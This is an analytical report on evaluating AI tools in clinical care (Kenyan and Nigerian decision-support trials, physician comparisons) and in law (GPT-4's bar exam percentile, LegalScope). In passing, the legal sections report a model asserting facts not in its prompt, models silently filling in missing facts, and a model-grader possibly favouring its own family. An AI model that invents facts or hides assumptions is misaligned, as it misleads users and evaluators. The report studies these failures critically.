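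A second comparison, published as a preprint soon afterwards, had the opposite result. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, used 620 questions that physicians had sent to OpenEvidence. They showed 149 physicians pairs of answers, without naming the systems, and asked which was better. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's win rate was 24.7 percentage points higher than its loss rate. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5's win rate was 21.1 points lower than its loss rate.

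OpenEvidence ran the survey, although Feng and colleagues are not affiliated with the company. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 1.2% completed the evaluation. About half of these respondents had OpenEvidence accounts, but those without accounts also favored the tool. Physicians who judged the same pair of answers often disagreed, with agreement beyond chance ranging from 0.09 to 0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

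Each side won on questions from its own platform, but the two studies also reached opposite results on HealthBench, so the source of the questions doesn't fully explain the disagreement. On HealthBench, general models led when AI models did the grading, and OpenEvidence led when physicians compared answers side by side, though by less than on its own users' questions. The studies also tested different model versions. A hospital choosing between these tools would learn more from a blind comparison on its own doctors' questions than from either study.

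### Google's chatbot in a primary care clinic

The models in these experiments did not interact with patients. Google has tested one that does, AMIE, a chatbot that interviews patients and suggests possible diagnoses. In earlier tests with actors playing patients, AMIE matched or exceeded primary care doctors on most measures. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) covers about 100 real patients who talked to AMIE before appointments at an academic primary care clinic.

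A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it if the patient seemed to be at risk. None was stopped for safety, and both patients and clinicians responded well. This is encouraging, but the numbers are small. If 3% of conversations had a problem that called for a stop, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100 conversations.

The patients were also low-risk. As Sivanathan and colleagues point out, clinic staff had already decided that they did not need emergency care. Each had a single complaint, spoke English and used a computer. These precautions were sensible for a first trial, but they excluded most of the people for whom a chatbot's mistake could be fatal. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether talking to AMIE improved patients' care. The paper concludes that larger, comparative studies are needed.

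### What a benchmark score predicts about clinical performance

A single study's result may depend on an unusual model or an odd set of cases. A buyer would learn more from two rankings of many models, one by benchmark score and one by clinical performance. The Spearman correlation measures how closely two such rankings agree. It is 1 if the models are in the same order in both and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

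Suppose, for illustration, that the correlation between benchmark scores and clinical scores were 0.6, and that both roughly followed a bell curve. If a buyer picked two of the models at random, the one with the higher benchmark score would also do better clinically about 70% of the time, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated. A hospital that knew nothing else about two products should then prefer the one with the higher benchmark score.

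However, buyers usually choose among the leading models, whose scores are close together, rather than between random ones. For two models in the top tenth on the benchmark, the same calculation gives about 60%. Price, privacy or a small trial with the hospital's own staff could then easily matter more than the difference in scores.

A correlation also doesn't measure how good the best model is. If every model in the ranking missed twice as many emergencies, their order and the correlation would stay the same. A buyer therefore can't convert a MedQA score of 96% into an expected number of mistakes per hundred patients, or judge whether that number is acceptable.

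Few evaluations could supply such a number. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a review of 519 evaluations of language models in medicine published up to early 2024. Only 5% of those evaluations used data from real patient care. A later review of 4,609 studies found 19 prospective randomised trials with real-world data.

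## AI advice for health workers in Kenya and Nigeria

Experiments on written cases, like those that compared o1 with physicians, end once someone has graded the answers. To learn whether a model's advice helps patients, researchers have to give the advice to health workers and track what happens to their patients. They have done this in Kenya and come close to it in Nigeria. In both countries, the person giving treatment often isn't a doctor. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, provide much of Kenya's primary care and often have no senior colleague to ask.

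### How AI Consult works

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. In early 2024 it added a button to its electronic records that clinical officers could press to have a language model comment on a patient's notes, but they used it in only about 60% of visits. In January 2025 Penda replaced it with AI Consult, a version that runs automatically.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the software works. Whenever a clinical officer fills in the patient's complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medication and moves to another field, the software sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action, in under three seconds on average.

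- Green means no concerns and appears as a tick.
- Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell, which the officer can open or ignore.
- Red means a safety-critical problem and opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

The officer makes every decision and can leave the plan unchanged even after a red alert. Penda adjusted the threshold for red because early versions flagged so many gaps in patients' histories that officers might have stopped paying attention.

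Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, describes one case in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). She thought a four-month-old boy had a cold until a yellow alert from the AI tool prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri finds about half of the tool's recommendations helpful and says the rest are seldom wrong.

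### Fewer errors in the records

Penda and OpenAI studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at each clinic access to a tool called AI Consult. A panel of 108 physicians reviewed the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. After a one-month settling-in period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

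Korom and colleagues estimate that the tool avoided one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. Those figures imply that the panel found diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and treatment errors in about 57% and 49%. UCSF's *Editor's Pick* warns that such high error rates, and an unusual way of measuring diagnostic errors, may have inflated the benefit. If strict reviewers count minor flaws as errors, a drop in errors may make little difference to patients.

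The reviewers also saw only what the clinician had written. A clinician who asked about a cough but didn't record the answer looks the same on paper as one who never asked. By the end of the study, clinicians with AI Consult wrote notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for the others. The largest reduction, 32%, was in history-taking errors, where writing more is most likely to earn a better mark. Better notes can't explain the entire drop in errors, though, since reviewers also found fewer wrong medications.

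Two physicians who read the same record often disagreed about whether it contained a treatment error, with agreement of 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the physicians didn't know which health workers had the tool, so random disagreement would be more likely to hide a difference between the groups than to create one.

The benefit also depended on Penda's efforts to get clinicians to use the tool. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could have been chance. Penda then coached the clinicians and showed each one how they compared with colleagues in resolving red alerts. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to about 20%, but stayed at 40% in the comparison group, where the software recorded the alerts but didn't show them. A clinic that installed the software without similar efforts might get only the first month's result.

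AI coaching can also teach health workers to write notes that pass the software's checks. The measured reduction in treatment errors was 19% to 22% when OpenAI's own models graded the records, larger than when physicians graded them. Korom and colleagues suggest that the difference may be due to Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it.

In follow-up calls about a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had AI Consult said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients. That difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients gave no answer. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. A Kenyan surgeon recalls in *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* (Okumu, 2026) that *Time* magazine covered the error reductions, which felt like a turning point to people in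 global development. However, these were errors in the written records of visits, and the study had not shown that patients recovered more often.

### The randomised trial

A later trial's main outcome was patients' recovery. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports on 9,691 patients seen by 103 clinical officers between April and July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 52 of the officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it.

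Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Six Kenyan family physicians then decided which patients had experienced treatment failure, meaning they returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Neither the callers nor the physicians knew which officers had the tool.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The data are compatible with anything from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase.

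People can therefore describe the same result in very different ways. Michigan Public reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives the raw rates, which were slightly worse for patients with the tool.

### Why the raw and adjusted results point in different directions

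The raw odds ratio is 1.08, while the adjusted figure is below 1. Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but it may be because the two groups of patients were spread very unevenly across clinics, as the study randomised officers rather than patients. At the Kawangware clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and 24 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, 90 saw an officer with the tool and 585 saw one without it.

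If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the group with more patients there will look worse whatever the tool does. Here is an invented example with two clinics, in which the tool prevents a fifth of failures at each:

| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with mild cases | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 16 of 2,000 (0.8%) |
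| Clinic with serious cases | 80 of 2,000 (4.0%) | 96 of 3,000 (3.2%) |
| Both clinics | 110 of 5,000 (2.20%) | 112 of 5,000 (2.24%) |

The tool helped at both clinics, although the combined totals show slightly more failures with it. The adjustment roughly amounts to comparing patients within each clinic, which reveals the benefit.

The adjustment for individual officers is less reliable because each officer worked only with the tool or only without it. A few officers with many failures in the AI Consult group would raise its raw total more than they would raise the adjusted estimate, but nobody can tell whether they would have had fewer failures without the tool. The paper doesn't report failures by clinic or by officer, so it isn't clear how much each adjustment contributed.

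The adjusted figure is the better estimate, and the researchers treated it as their main result, but it is still uncertain. They also report that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool. These estimates aren't independent, because the statistical model behind them pulls each clinic's result towards the average, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 14 separate results would be.

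### Better plans, and no sign of harm

In a sample of 2,000 visits, reviewers preferred the records of officers with AI Consult. The odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis, 71% for the treatment plan and 68% for the completeness of the notes. The software let officers copy its suggestions into the record, so the ratings may partly reflect GPT-4o's writing.

The researchers found much less change in particular decisions. Officers with the tool were no more likely to use antibiotics correctly in patients with a fever, to diagnose high blood pressure or to recognise malnutrition in children. Some of these groups were small, with only 315 feverish patients in the antibiotic comparison, so moderate improvements could have gone unnoticed. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the model cost to run.

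Seventeen patients treated without AI Consult and 14 treated with it died or went to hospital. Independent reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. These results suggest that it does not commonly cause serious harm, but the trial had only six deaths, far too few to compare death rates. Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe in their summary, but caution that the trial could not detect rare harms or establish that care with the tool is as safe as care without it.

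### Why a modest benefit is hard to detect

Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever the clinician does. At a failure rate of 2%, a group of about 4,650 patients will have about 93 failures, and chance alone can easily make two such groups differ by up to 27. A tool that prevented 23% of failures would prevent only about 21 in a group that size, so the trial could easily have missed the benefit.

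The researchers had chosen a sample big enough to detect a much larger effect, a halving of treatment failures from 2% to 1%. Under similar assumptions, reliably detecting a 23% reduction would take roughly 40,000 patients. Detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many patients, because the required number grows with the square of the precision needed.

Deaths and hospital admissions are even rarer. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in their rates. Bilal Mateen, a senior author, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to show a meaningful difference, and the team decided not to extend the trial.

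A large improvement in decisions can also produce a very small improvement in health. Suppose AI Consult prevents treatment errors in 7% of visits, as the 2025 study implies, and that one in 50 such errors leads to treatment failure, a figure invented for illustration. It would prevent 1.4 failures per 1,000 patients. Alastair Denniston, a co-author, makes the same point in the University of Birmingham's announcement. Many patients have conditions that pass without treatment, so better reasoning may change their outcomes very little.

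Two weeks may also be too short to detect some benefits. Treating high blood pressure, for example, mostly prevents strokes and heart attacks years later, and the trial would have missed that benefit.

### A second examination in Nigeria

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in Kano, in northern Nigeria, that tested whether better records reflect better decisions. A physician examined every patient after the health worker did, and could therefore judge the health worker's plan against that examination as well as the notes.

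The study covered 660 visits to two private clinics. A community health worker with a three-year diploma questioned and examined the patient and drafted a plan. A language model commented on the draft, and the health worker revised it. A physician then saw and treated the patient separately, so neither the health worker's plan nor the model's advice affected anyone's care. Afterwards, the physician compared the original and revised plans without being told which was which. In the early weeks, a software error always showed physicians the original plan first, so the comparisons of ratings use only later visits.

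After receiving the model's advice, the health workers changed the prescriptions in 54% of cases and the diagnosis in 41%. They reported in 95% of cases that the model had helped them provide better care.

The physicians who had seen the patients mostly disagreed. They found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the rate for the revised plans was only 0.9 percentage points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. The share of plans that left out a needed medication fell from 38.3% to 35.8%, but the number of tests the physicians considered useless rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients.

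Three academic physicians then reviewed the written records of 59 patients, with two of them rating each case. They found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the error rate was 16 percentage points lower in the revised ones. For the same patients, the physicians who had been present found a reduction of only 4 points. The researchers had picked patients whose original plan looked especially harmful or whose rating had changed a lot, so these cases were not typical. With so few patients, the size of the gap between the two sets of reviewers is also uncertain.

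Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model often prompted the health worker to deal with it, even though its instructions described this as a low priority at these clinics. The academics thought the extra care would help a great deal. The treating physicians may have thought that the patients had come for something else or wouldn't keep taking the drugs. They may also have underestimated the long-term danger, in which case the academics were right.

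The researchers checked the plans against laboratory tests, which didn't depend on anyone's opinion of the plan. They offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms. The model's advice led health workers to order fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative, which is useful because they wanted to test more than half the patients and under 3% had the disease. But it also led them to add 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary tract infection, with only one positive result for each condition. The revised plans did not match treatment to the test results significantly better than the originals.

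### What a proxy outcome can miss

Researchers have good reason to use proxy outcomes such as a reviewer's rating, because they can require far smaller samples than patient outcomes. In the Kenyan trial, 2,000 records were enough to show that reviewers preferred the AI-assisted notes, but nearly 10,000 patients were too few to determine whether patients did better with the assistance.

A proxy is useful only if improving it also improves the outcome it stands for. The Nigerian results show how the first can improve without the second, even before treatment begins. If a health worker forgets to ask about a symptom, the model can still help turn the remaining facts into a consistent, well-written plan. A reviewer who sees only the record cannot notice the omission, but a physician who has examined the patient can.

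Abaluck and colleagues tested whether missing information explained the model's weak advice by giving the model the physician's description of the patient along with the health worker's plan. Its advice on tests moved closer to the physician's choices, but its other advice hardly changed. Poor notes therefore seem to explain only part of the problem.

The physicians' judgments are also imperfect proxies. Under their own plans, the physicians would have tested four of the 49 patients whose tests showed anaemia. The health workers would have tested four under their original plans and five under their revised ones. Some advice that the study counts as unhelpful because it differs from the physician's plan may have been right.

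Even patients' own reports can be misleading. In the 2025 Kenyan study, 7.9% of patients who had received an inappropriate medication sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that people judge a visit partly by whether they got the medicine they wanted.

### Whether clinicians catch the model's mistakes

Having a clinician make the final decision, which developers often cite in response to worries about wrong advice, protects patients only if clinicians can tell good advice from bad. Lay users in the Oxford experiment could barely do so.

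The health workers in Kano did little better. The model made an average of 3.8 recommendations per patient, of which about 53% would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's and 35% would have moved it further away. Health workers followed 37% of the helpful recommendations and 34% of the unhelpful ones. They were selective about how much advice they took, but only slightly more likely to reject unhelpful recommendations than helpful ones.

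Some harmful advice from the earlier, button-operated version of AI Consult also appeared in Kenyan officers' final records. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visit records from 2024. The model gave actively harmful advice in 115 visits, and 67 (58%) of the harmful recommendations appeared in the final record, although officers changed their notes in only 38% of visits overall. Some of the 67 may have matched what the officer had already written rather than changed the officer's mind. The tool also fully removed a risk from the officer's original notes in 118 visits.

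In the later randomised trial, the more common problem was that officers didn't act on good advice. The expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel judged their response unjustified in 716 cases. In at least 484 of those, officers had followed some or all of the advice, so many had evidently acted on an alert without fixing the problem.

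The panel may have been too harsh, because an officer might have had a good reason that wasn't in the notes, such as a drug being out of stock. But ignoring an alert can be serious. In the 2025 study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after AI Consult had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. The clinician may not have seen them, because the software did not display red alerts reliably at that stage.

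Doctors with more training can gain a good deal from AI advice and still accept some of its errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians who work in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw the choice made by CORA, a system that searches guidelines and textbooks and has a language model answer from what it finds (retrieval-augmented generation). The physicians read the passages CORA cited, judged whether they supported its answer, and could then change their own. Nobody had told them that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

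Across 736 paired decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. No group reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the gain may have come from thinking again.

On 48 occasions the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. The physician kept the right answer 31 times, or about two-thirds of the time. The citations made a large difference:

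| Physician's view of the citations | Adopted CORA's right answer after being wrong | Kept their own right answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Here, physicians who believed that a citation supported a wrong answer usually gave up their own correct one, although citations are meant to help doctors check answers. The physicians often failed to notice when a cited passage discussed the right disease and drug but did not show that the answer was correct.

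These figures come from only 48 decisions, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random. The wrong answers with convincing citations may have been more plausible mistakes that would have fooled physicians even without citations. The study also used exam-style questions, so it doesn't show how physicians respond to advice about a patient in front of them.

If physicians kept the habits they had in this study and made their mistakes independently of the model, a model that was right less than about 57% of the time would make them less accurate overall. CORA was well above that threshold, with about 86% accuracy on the questions from which the researchers drew their sample. But a model with high average accuracy can still fall below that threshold for one group of patients.

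## GPT-4's bar exam percentile and what law exams predict

In medicine, researchers have followed patients to learn whether a model's advice helps them, but the best-known claim about AI in law comes from an exam. OpenAI announced at GPT-4's launch on March 14, 2023, that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score in the top 10% of test takers. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored in the bottom 10%.

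GPT-4 passed the bar exam by a wide margin. Its percentile is much less certain, because the same score can be near the 90th percentile or below the 50th, depending on the comparison group.

### Where the "top 10%" came from

*GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) describes the test behind the claim. Law professors Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito ran it with the legal technology company Casetext. According to Molander's *Just the Beginning*, Katz thought in December 2022 that a model would quite possibly pass the multiple-choice half within 18 months. A model did so in about three months. Casetext had a stake in the result because its legal assistant, CoCounsel, ran on GPT-4, as LawNext reported in *GPT takes the bar exam again* (2023).

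GPT-4 scored 158 on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the written half, each out of 200. Its total of 298 (297 in some sources) was above the pass mark everywhere that uses the Uniform Bar Examination, which is 270 in most states.

OpenAI's technical report explains how the company calculated percentiles for exams such as the SAT, but gives no source for GPT-4's bar exam percentile. NCBE, which writes the exam, doesn't publish percentiles. In *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at MIT, looked for the basis of the figure and found only a footnote in a draft of Katz and Bommarito's paper. The footnote relied on a percentile chart from Illinois' February 2019 exam, according to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023). That chart puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

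GPT-4 outscored nine-tenths of February bar exam candidates, who are an unusually weak group. Most of them have already failed the exam. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeaters. The median score on the state's charts is about 264 for February and 282 for July.

### One score, four comparison groups

Martínez compared GPT-4's score with four groups. A percentile of 62 means that GPT-4 scored higher than 62% of the group.

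| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple-choice half | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers in Illinois | about 90 | 95 | 69 |
| July takers in Illinois | 68 | 86 | 48 |
| First-time takers | 62 | 79 | 42 |
| First-time takers who passed | 45 | 69 | 15 |

The first two rows come from Illinois' charts. No such chart exists for the other two groups, so Martínez estimated their score distributions by assuming a normal distribution, or bell curve. This requires only a mean (μ) and a standard deviation (σ), which measures how widely scores spread around the mean. First-time takers average 143.8 on the multiple-choice half. NCBE scales the written half to match, so Martínez doubled that figure to get an overall mean of 287.6.

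He worked out the standard deviation from results in New York, which has the most candidates. If x is the pass mark there, and z is the number of standard deviations from the mean that corresponds to the share of people who failed, then:

σ = (x − μ) / z

His results imply a standard deviation of about 35 points. GPT-4's score of 298 is 10.4 points, or 0.30 standard deviations, above the mean, which is the 62nd percentile of a normal distribution.

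To compare GPT-4 with people who passed, he removed everyone who scored below 270, about 31% of first-time takers. GPT-4 had outscored 62% of all first-time takers, including that 31%, so it outscored 31 of every 69 who passed, or 45%. The paper's table and results section also give the 45th percentile, but its abstract gives the 48th, which is the paper's figure for a score of 300.

The assumptions could be somewhat off, since New York's candidates may not be typical of the country's, but the estimate for first-time takers barely depends on them. A standard deviation of 30 would put GPT-4 at the 64th percentile, and one of 40 at the 60th. Among those who passed, the same change moves it from the 49th to the 41st, so the disagreement between the abstract and the table is smaller than the uncertainty in the method.

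The 15th percentile on the written half is probably a little low. Martínez excluded everyone who scored below 135 on that half, as if they had all failed, but some of them would have passed because of their multiple-choice scores. GPT-4 scored 140 on the written half, higher than any of them.

In Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, he says the fairest comparison is with first-time takers, or with people who passed if the aim is to compare GPT-4 with actual lawyers. He acknowledges in the paper that even the second comparison has a weakness, because candidates gain little by scoring above the pass mark. A high percentile therefore partly reflects other people's lack of interest in a higher score.

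### How the score itself held up

Martínez also tested whether the score of 298 was right. He gave GPT-4 the official multiple-choice questions 50 times under varied settings, and it answered 75.6% correctly, compared with 75.7% in the original test.

The wording of the prompt changed GPT-4's percentile more than comparing it with February rather than July takers did. When simply asked to answer the question, GPT-4 got 70.9% right. With detailed instructions and worked examples, it got 79.5%, which raised it from the 64th to the 87th percentile among first-time takers on this half of the exam.

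He could not confirm the written score in the same way. In a real bar exam, trained graders use a detailed scoring guide and first mark 30 sample essays to check that they agree. Katz and colleagues graded GPT-4's essays themselves, at first without blinding, by comparing them with good answers published by Maryland, which doesn't say what scores those answers received. Other lawyers then graded blinded samples and gave scores at least as high, but apparently they also lacked the official guide and training.

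If the true written score were nine points lower, GPT-4 would fall from the 42nd to the 24th percentile among first-time takers on the written half. It would still pass comfortably, because with 158 on the multiple-choice half it needed only 112 on the written half to reach a total of 270.

Katz and Bommarito stood by the 90th percentile and told Reuters it was conservative, because they had thrown out GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the pandemic, which may have set back students' learning. But the July chart that gives the 68th percentile is from 2018, so it also predates the pandemic. Neither point answers the objection that most February candidates are repeaters. The published version of their paper emphasises that GPT-4's total of about 297 exceeds every state's pass mark, which is a much better-supported claim.

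### Choosing an answer and writing one

GPT-4's weaker written score matters because lawyers write far more often than they answer multiple-choice questions. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and models grade legal writing, cites an experiment in which GPT-4's help raised law students' results by 29 percentile points on multiple-choice questions but didn't raise their essay results.

A similar split appears in India. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (Juvekar, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 6,218 multiple-choice questions from two law school admission tests and two exams for aspiring judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the average top scorer on all four exams. On the preliminary exam for Delhi's judicial service, it averaged 182.5 out of 200, compared with 162.7 for the top candidates.

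They also used the written exam for advocates-on-record, the only lawyers who may file cases in India's Supreme Court. Five certified advocates-on-record graded answers by three models and by the top candidate of 2023, without knowing which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of the models. Its average marks across the five graders were:

| Paper | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Top candidate |
|---|---|---|
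| Practice and procedure | 68.4 | 81.6 |
| Advocacy and ethics | 72.0 | 72.4 |
| Leading cases | 62.4 | 74.4 |

Juvekar and colleagues call the result on leading cases a statistical tie, but four of the five graders put the candidate ahead by 12 to 18 points. The researchers left out the exam's drafting paper because an examiner had judged a trial draft by Gemini "not evaluable" for not following the court's required format.

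But a model that does worse than the top candidate may still write better than most advocates. The graders may also have guessed which answers came from a model, since some of those answers opened with phrases such as "As an aspiring Advocate on Record".

Models did far worse on Japan's bar exam. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026) tested three models on 21 questions from the written papers of 2021 to 2023, using three kinds of prompt. Law faculty graded the 189 answers, which averaged 25.6 out of 100. In the real exam, a score below 25 means instant failure. The graders rated ten answers "good" and none "excellent".

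When prompts included the relevant statutes, the share of graders' comments about missing or wrong statutes fell from 34% to 17%. The share about weak application of the law to the facts fell only from 31% to 28%. Errors in finding the law therefore seem easier to fix than errors in applying it.

The models were GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus, all now old. Only one expert graded each subject, and legal graders often disagree. Nagl cites a German study in which 15 or 16 people marked the same scripts, and the highest and lowest marks for each script differed by an average of 6.47 points on an 18-point scale. The Japanese experts didn't grade any human candidates' answers, so the 25.6 doesn't show how far the models were behind human candidates.

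Claude Opus 5's 76.4 points on German public law suggest that newer models write better exam answers. On Thai bar essays, where the pass mark is 15 out of 30, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored 20, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 16, and five other models scored between 8 and 12. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports that two of these eight models passed, but by its scores three did. Three out of eight is about the same pass rate as the students', of whom 15 out of 42 passed.

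In *TW-LegalBench* (2026), five models reached the admission threshold on the written part of Taiwan's bar exam. However, language models graded the answers, and they can give much higher marks than an exam committee would. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), a Polish study described by Nagl, a committee failed three model-written judgments on the exam for a public procurement appeals board, giving them 8 to 37 out of 100. A language model gave the same judgments 85 to 90, even though it had the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis.

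Small models can still fail multiple-choice law exams. Qwen3.8-27B scored 88 out of 175 on Japan's 2026 exam, below the pass mark of 99, according to *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026). It scored 104 when it could retrieve legal material, but repeated runs of the same system can differ by 10 to 16 points, so it might fail on another attempt. Human candidates averaged 118.1.

### From exam questions to real cases

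Han and colleagues published *LegalScope*, the comparison of exam and case scores described earlier, in November 2026. Most of its exam questions come from US bar exams, and the rest come from China, the United Kingdom and Australia. For the cases, the researchers picked out 138 legal issues from 56 Chinese court judgments. They wrote two prompts with the same facts for each issue, one asking the model to defend the court's decision and the other asking the model to attack the decision. A model therefore can't do well just by guessing how the court ruled.

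The model writes one paragraph on the facts and one applying the law. It cannot search, and the prompt omits the laws that the court cited. An AI grader scores whether the cited law is relevant, whether the answer keeps to the assigned side and the given facts, and whether the argument is sound.

The correlation of 0.817 between exam and case scores is quite uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.563 to 0.928. Among the 14 models with the highest exam scores, the correlation calculated from the published figures is only about 0.25, though some of that drop would occur in any comparison limited to models with similar scores.

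In a smaller analysis of 14 models, Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.808 between case scores and scores on C-Eval, a general knowledge test in Chinese. When they removed one weak model, Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation fell to −0.522. The correlation between case scores and Chinese law exam scores fell only from 0.831 to 0.616. These figures are rough because the analysis included so few models, but they suggest that law exams provide some information about legal work that a general test doesn't.

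Exam scores can also fail to show progress. Grok 4.5 had the same exam score as Grok 4.3 but scored 10.2 points higher on the cases. Conversely, raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from medium to high added 8.3 points on the exams but only 1.8 on the cases.

Many of the errors on cases had little to do with ignorance of the law. In one malpractice dispute, Qwen3 235B had to defend a court's refusal to order a second expert appraisal. It wrote that the original appraisers had reviewed all the outpatient records and electrocardiogram materials, but that information was not in the prompt. A lawyer who filed that paragraph would be asserting facts without evidence.

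GPT-5.5 graded the cases and was also one of the models tested. On ten prompts that two lawyers also graded, GPT-5.5 gave GPT-5.4 Mini 91.7 and Gemini 3 Flash 70.8, while the lawyers gave GPT-5.4 Mini 76.7 and Gemini 82.5. Han and colleagues say they cannot rule out that GPT-5.5 favours the style of its own model family.

### People without a lawyer

Even *LegalScope*'s real cases reach the model as short summaries, with the legal issue already identified. Lou and Shin (2026) argue in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* that in every legal benchmark they know of, someone with legal training has already chosen the relevant facts, put them in order and made clear what stage the case has reached. This preparation is a large part of what lawyers do for their clients, and a tenant fighting an eviction usually can't do it.

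A benchmark score is a much better estimate of how well a model works when a lawyer writes the prompt than when a tenant does. This matters because developers and researchers often claim that legal AI will help people who can't afford a lawyer. In about three-quarters of the 20 million civil cases filed in US state courts each year, at least one party has no lawyer.

Lou and Shin cite an experiment in which lay people and lawyers drafted claims from the same facts. The lay people were worse at reporting the legally relevant details, and retired judges rated their claims lower without knowing who had written them. Participants in the Oxford experiment had similar trouble describing medical symptoms.

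Lou and Shin's new experiment is weaker evidence. They took 100 multiple-choice law questions and either added typos or surrounded the question with sentences about beautiful scenery. Accuracy generally fell, and the models' ranking changed. But they tested only three small, old OpenAI models, and they added a typo every two to four words, which is far more than most people make. The altered questions also still contained every relevant fact, whereas a tenant asking for legal help is more likely to leave one out, such as the date of a notice, than to add a description of scenery.

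A good model could prompt the user for that date, so the argument depends on whether models detect missing facts. Lou and Shin cite research in which models given incomplete requests filled in the missing facts without flagging the assumption 41.1% of the time. They also cite evidence that training models to reason better makes them less likely to decline a question they can't answer. They worry that the gap between people with and without lawyers could therefore widen as benchmark scores rise.

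That is possible, but nobody has yet measured the gap over time. A wider gap wouldn't mean that people without lawyers were worse off than before. Many of them have no other source of advice, so a tool may still help them even if it helps lawyers more.

### Tests of professional work

Vendors still use bar questions as benchmarks. Chen and colleagues used 608 of them to evaluate Thomson, the Thomson Reuters model. Vendors now also promote their products with tests of professional tasks. In September 2026, OpenAI launched Astra for Law, which combines its GPT-6 Astra model with an index of US case law, statutes and regulations, according to The News International's *OpenAI launches Astra for Law* (2026). Two months later, OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* (2026) advertised that the product had placed first in an evaluation across 24 areas of law and achieved top results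 in brief writing and legal research.

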